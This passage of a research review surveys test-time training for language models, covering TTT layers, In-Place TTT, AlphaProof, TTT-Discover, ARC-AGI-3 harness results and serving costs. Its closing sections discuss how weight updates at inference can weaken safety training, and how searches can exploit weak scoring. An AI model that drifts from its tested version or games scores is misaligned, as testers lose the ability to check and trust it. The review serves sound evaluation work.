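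TTT-E2E did no better than the model without updates. Both sets of scores are about what one would expect if the models found the code only when it was still inside the 8K window, which covers half of a 16K text and a sixteenth of a 128K text. Tandon and colleagues attribute the failure to compression, which discards details that seem irrelevant. Predicting the next word of a novel depends largely on style, subject and plot, and an arbitrary code has little to do with these.

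Training is also slow on short texts. On an H200 processor, TTT-E2E trained 3.4 times as slowly as full attention with 8K-token texts, although it was 1.2 times as fast with 128K-token texts. Most training uses short texts, so the slowdown is a serious limitation. It is partly due to the gradients of gradients, which standard fast attention software does not support. Tandon and colleagues propose starting from an already trained Transformer to shorten training, but did not test this.

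### Do key-value layers memorise?

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, February 2026) challenged the usual account of TTT layers, in which the inner loop stores key-value pairs and a query retrieves them. On that account, better storage should give better results.

Their experiments contradicted this. They ran extra inner steps on each input in trained models, which fitted the key-value pairs more closely but made the models worse at their tasks. They also retrained models from scratch with gradient ascent, so that each inner step made the fit worse, and found little change in performance. Replacing the queries with keys also made little difference, although a memory should need a query to select what it returns. In a trained model, the queries and keys had very different distributions, so the layer was applying its memory to inputs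 unlike those it had trained on.

The table gives the perplexity of the LaCT language model in these tests and in two simplified versions.

| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 |
| Queries replaced with keys | 16.18 |
| Updates to the last layer only | 15.93 |
| Plain linear attention | 16.80 |

Liu and colleagues explain the results with algebra. Write the memory as $f(x)=\phi(x)W$, where $\phi$ stands for its hidden layers and $W$ for a linear last layer. After one gradient step on a key $k$, the output for a query $q$ is

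$$o=\phi_{t+1}(q)\left(W_t+\phi_t(k)^{\top}g_t\right),\qquad g_t=-\eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial f_t(k)}$$

The inner step adds the product of a transformed key, $\phi_t(k)$, and a vector $g_t$ that acts as the value. Linear attention builds its memory the same way, by adding products of keys and values. Gradient ascent only reverses the sign of $g_t$, and the outer loop can compensate by learning values with the opposite sign. Extra inner steps hurt performance because they change an operation that the rest of the network learned to use.

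This is strong evidence that these layers do not work by fitting keys to values as accurately as possible. It is weaker evidence against memory in a broader sense, since linear attention also carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Both architectures in the experiments, LaCT and an image model called ViTTT, use a loss that rewards a large product between the prediction and the value. With a linear memory, that loss adds the same amount each time a pair appears, without correcting any error. In the scalar example, gradient ascent on the squared error would instead take the memory from 0 to −1 and then to −2.5, further from 2 each time. The theorem allows a squared-error loss, but Liu and colleagues did not test gradient ascent on a model that uses one.

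They limit their argument to key-value methods and exclude end-to-end ones such as TTT-E2E. They also class Nested Learning as end-to-end, which Tandon and colleagues do not. Some of the algebra would still apply to TTT-E2E, because a single gradient step on a linear layer has the same product form under any loss. But TTT-E2E has no separately learned values that could compensate for a reversed sign, and nobody has shown that it would still work under the same tests. Tandon and colleagues found that replacing the key-value loss with next-token prediction lowered test loss from 2.819 to 2.806 in a 760-million-parameter model with 8K tokens of context.

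### Adapting existing language models

TTT layers and TTT-E2E normally require training a model from scratch. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo et al., 2026) avoids this by using weights that language models already have. It leaves attention unchanged and uses the last matrix in each selected MLP as fast weights, starting from their trained values. The model updates these matrices after each chunk of text, often 512 or 1,024 tokens.

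Earlier TTT designs took the key and the value from the same token. In-Place TTT instead builds the value from nearby tokens, including later ones, so that the memory associates a passage with what follows it. The outer loop still has to train the network to use these updates. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without In-Place TTT. At 128K tokens, the model scored 77.0% on RULER with In-Place TTT and 74.8% without it.

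*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) keeps the same fast weights but uses a different value: the model's internal representation of the next token, taken from the same layer. At inference, the method, TTT-NTP, reads the prompt once and calculates a single weight change by ridge regression, which fits the keys to these values while penalising large changes. It then writes the answer and restores the original weights. TTT-NTP raised Llama-3.1-8B's average RULER score over texts of 4K to 32K tokens from 55.8% to 59.7%.

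In the same experiments, all four language models tested scored lower with In-Place TTT than in their original form. This does not necessarily contradict Feng and colleagues' results, because the comparisons differ. Ouyang and colleagues gave each model at most 2 billion tokens of extra training, which lowered the scores of three of the four models even without fast weights. Compared with models given the same extra training, In-Place TTT scored 1.8 points higher on Llama and 0.4 to 2.0 points lower on the other three. It may need much more training before it helps.

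Answering questions about realistic texts is a harder test than RULER. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Select-TTT* that In-Place TTT raised accuracy on questions about long chat histories only from 33.4% to 33.6%. When they strengthened the updates from passages known to contain the answer, accuracy rose to 37.8%. Strengthening the updates from irrelevant passages lowered it. Their method therefore estimates each passage's relevance to the question and scales its update accordingly, so the model needs the question before it writes the text into its weights.

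Kim and Kothari (2026) changed the outer loop instead in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*. They trained LaCT on events from simulated text games and waited at least 4,096 tokens after a fact appeared before asking about it, so the model had to retain the fact or update it when it changed. The model then reached 31.1% accuracy on BABILong, which hides simple reasoning problems in long texts, compared with 25.6% after training on the events alone. Kim and Kothari note that part of the gain may come from practice at answering questions, regardless of the delay.

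## What do weight updates at inference add, and what do they complicate?

Developers usually test a new model with its weights fixed. If training on a single problem can improve the model's results on that problem, those tests understate what it can do. Much of the evidence for such improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and gradient steps make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Unlike per-task fine-tuning on ARC puzzles, this method needs no worked examples.

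### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), its 3-billion-parameter network proposes proof steps and estimates how promising the current position is. Its ordinary reinforcement learning used 80 million formal statements, which another model had translated from about a million problems in everyday mathematical language.

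*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof trains again when a problem is especially hard. It generates many variants of the target problem, then runs reinforcement learning on only the target and those variants. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so if every attempt at the target fails, they all get the same score and the model has no success to learn from. It may still be able to prove an easier variant, such as a special case, and what it learns there may help with the target.

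Google DeepMind used this method during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and published the details in *Nature* in November 2025. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. This score is only loosely comparable to students' scores, because people first translated the problems into Lean and some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of 4.5 hours.

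The contest result does not separate the effect of the extra training from that of AlphaProof's search and earlier training. Aristotle, a Lean prover from the company Harmonic, allows a more direct comparison. When it fails to prove a problem, it retrains on its own attempts, including attempts at lemmas, the smaller results that a proof builds on. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that retraining let it solve difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same search budget. That budget presumably excludes the compute used for retraining.

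### TTT-Discover

TTT-Discover, the method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, tries to find a single solution that beats the best one known. It uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and one gradient step updates a LoRA adapter. A full run costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery takes only one exceptional attempt. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

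$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\,e^{\beta R(s,a)}\Big]$$

where $s$ is the solution the model starts from, $a$ is its new attempt, $R$ is the score and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the best attempts. Suppose three attempts score 0, 1 and 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares them with their average, which gives −1, 0 and +1, so it neither encourages nor discourages the middle one. With $\beta=2$, the corresponding values are about −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, and the update discourages the middle attempt too. The system adjusts $\beta$ during the run, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one later has little effect.

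TTT-Discover also builds on its earlier solutions, favouring those that have led to high scores and giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

The table compares TTT-Discover with the best earlier result and with the same model making 25,600 independent attempts with frozen weights.

| Problem | Best earlier result | Frozen model | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
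| TriMul on an H100, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA-Decode, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder geometry contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Cleaning up cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Erdős' problem, from 1955, is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups so that no single difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. A good split proves an upper limit on a constant. TriMul and MLA-Decode are competitions to write fast programs for graphics processors. The MLA-Decode figures come from one of three test machines, and TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry on any of them. It also fell short of the record on one of two inequalities from analysis, and only matched the best known results for packing circles into a square.

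The frozen model is a weak baseline on some of these problems, but on Erdős' problem it also beat the earlier record, by more than a third of TTT-Discover's margin. OpenEvolve also searches with a frozen model, but builds on earlier solutions. It scored 0.70 on the cell data, almost as much as TTT-Discover, even though its long prompts left many attempts without room to finish.

Another experiment on TriMul separated the effects of updating weights and reusing earlier solutions. Every version made the same number of attempts. The researchers timed the results with their own software, which gave slightly different figures from the official leaderboard.

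| Weight updates | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| TTT-Discover's objective | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Average-score objective | Yes | 1,986 |
| TTT-Discover's objective | Yes | 1,203 |

Weight updates did almost nothing without reuse, and little with reuse when the objective was the average score. With reuse and TTT-Discover's objective, they cut the best time by about 40%, and the model's program beat the best human one. This is good evidence that training on one problem can extend what a model achieves, but the result covers a single problem, and the researchers acknowledge that more tuning could have improved the other versions.

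### Why the score has to be reliable

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely even when the scores are wrong. AlphaProof can check its proofs with Lean, and TTT-Discover can run a program, check its output and time it. An essay or a piece of medical advice has no comparable test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that systems use to judge their own improvement, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided assessment of its own work. Researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement where the signal is more reliable.

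TTT-Discover also needs scores fine-grained enough to separate a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. In its current form, it cannot handle problems where an attempt only passes or fails. AlphaProof handles such problems by training on easier variants.

An accurate score can still measure the wrong thing. Eric Sun, a professor at MIT who reviewed the cell-data result, cautioned that better benchmark scores may not lead to new biological insights. The organisers of the TriMul competition noted that the winning program stores some numbers at lower precision. The rules allow this, but it could cause errors in full-scale use. A search with frozen weights can exploit the same weaknesses in scoring, but training also makes the model more likely to exploit them in its next attempts.

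### How frozen models adapt

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the puzzle benchmark, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and goal while playing, so a model that could not adapt would do badly. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at first scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the organisers' harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn.

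OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but the organisers later found a similar effect with a newer model.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results on the semi-private games. In the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning effort, for about $26,000. A second harness with retained reasoning and compaction raised the score to 98.6% and cut the cost to about $17,000. The best score, 99.9%, came from the second harness at a lower reasoning effort. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI describes any weight updates during play, so a model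 can evidently learn an unfamiliar game from its context alone. The results don't show whether weight updates would have helped a weaker model.

Systems with frozen weights have also caught up in olympiad mathematics. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used three frozen versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to generate, check and revise proofs in ordinary language. Their system scored 30 points at the 2026 IMO, enough for gold, without Lean or any other tool. Seed-Prover, which does use Lean, stores what it learns about a problem as a pool of lemmas instead of changing its weights. According to *Seed-Prover* (2025), revising failed proofs let it solve a 2022 problem that otherwise took 8,192 separate attempts.

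### What would a fair comparison need?

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Prize 2024*, argue that a search method's score means little without its compute budget, because more computation can always raise the score. They estimate that a program-search system that scored about 42% on ARC-AGI-1 could reach 85% if it wrote around 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars. For the same reason, scores for methods that update weights at inference should be read alongside their compute budgets.

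A fair test of weight updates against a frozen model would give both the same starting model, problems, scoring and total computation, including computation spent on training. The frozen model should also be free to reason at length, keep notes and build on earlier attempts. Otherwise, a gain from weight updates may only reflect poor use of the frozen model, as GPT-5.6 Sol's first score on ARC-AGI-3 did.

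TTT-Discover's comparisons partly meet this standard. They use the same model and number of attempts, but the frozen versions do no training and could have used that computation for more attempts. More attempts might not have closed the gap on TriMul, because the frozen model's scores stopped improving during the run even when it reused earlier solutions.

An update also takes less compute per answer when more answers share it. Training once on a company's documents, for example, could help answer thousands of questions, while training on a single ARC puzzle helps with only one answer.

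### Serving many users

A server usually handles many requests together. Reading a large model's weights from memory takes much of the processing time, and one read can serve the whole batch. If each user has different weights, the server must read a separate set for each one and loses most of this saving. Full copies also take a lot of memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 gigabytes, so copies for 100 users would need 1.6 terabytes.

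LoRA adapters make it much easier to keep different weights for each user, because all users can share the original weights and only the small adapters differ. The server still has to finish training before it can answer, and training needs more memory than prediction. Providers save time by storing a model's calculations for text that many prompts share, but they may have to redo these calculations when the weights change.

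Another way to limit the added computation is to update only a small model. In Guidance-TTT, the method in *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model learns to propose high-level changes to a solution, and a much larger model writes the solution. Only the small model trains on the problem, so many users could in principle share the large one.

Chollet and colleagues expected such difficulties to keep test-time training out of commercial systems for "a couple of years", but predicted that it or a derivative "should become popular from 2026 onwards". Developers could use it through a commercial service by January 2026, when TTT-Discover ran on Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines. This falls short of a widely used assistant that updates its weights for every request. The prediction is hard to check for the largest providers because, as Chen and colleagues point out, outsiders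 can see only what leading labs publish about their work.

They also predicted that language models would improve on tasks unlike their training data mainly through test-time training. GPT-6 Astra's results count against this, at least for ARC-AGI-3.

### Retraining and self-edited weights

Retraining a chatbot on user conversations every week is not test-time training, even though it changes the weights after release. All users get the same new version, which the company can test before release. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* makes the same distinction, noting that even a chatbot that trains on fresh news every hour is the same model for everyone at any given moment.

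A language model can also edit its weights without gradient steps. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice maths problems. It could write code to change the weights and run itself up to 20 times to test the result. The software blocked gradients and optimisers but offered other tools, including one that weakens a layer's contribution along a chosen direction in the model's internal signals.

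The best edit, from the last of eight sessions, raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions, and two of the three edits it submitted brought a statistically significant gain. Some of the improvement probably comes from the model finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics. On one problem, the original model repeated a sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit, while the edited model answered correctly.

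Smaller models in the same family could not do this. The 2B model made no edit, the 4B model withdrew edits that had left it unable to solve any test problem, and the 9B model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 27B model's edit was a lasting change based on practice problems, so a developer could test the edited model before releasing it.

### Testing a model that changes

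Test-time training starts from the weights a developer tested and changes them slightly, so the model that answers a user may not have existed until that request arrived. If the system restores the original weights after each task, the changes cannot build up, and testers can run the update procedure on a sample of tasks and examine the resulting models. If the system keeps its updates, as online TTT does, the model can drift further from the tested version with every input.

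Frozen models raise a similar problem when they keep notes. Chen and colleagues observe that test-time weight updates typically last for one session, while changes to an agent's stored memory and tools can accumulate indefinitely. A frozen model with years of notes could therefore behave less like the tested version than a model that resets its weights after each task. The notes are at least much easier for people to read than a change spread over millions of weights.

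Forecasts of what a model can do face the same difficulty. Someone who sampled gpt-oss-120b 25,600 times on TriMul would have concluded that it could not come close to the best human program. Reusing earlier solutions closed most of the gap, and weight updates closed the rest, for about $500. Anyone can download an open model and train it further, so testers who want to find the limit of its abilities need to try both methods and report how much computation they used.

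Weight updates at inference can also weaken a model's safety training, even without harmful data. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports this effect in smaller models but almost none in the larger ones tested. As a first defence, Antonelli et al. propose that providers automatically check a model after each update, but they expect reliable protection to require safety training designed for models whose weights change.
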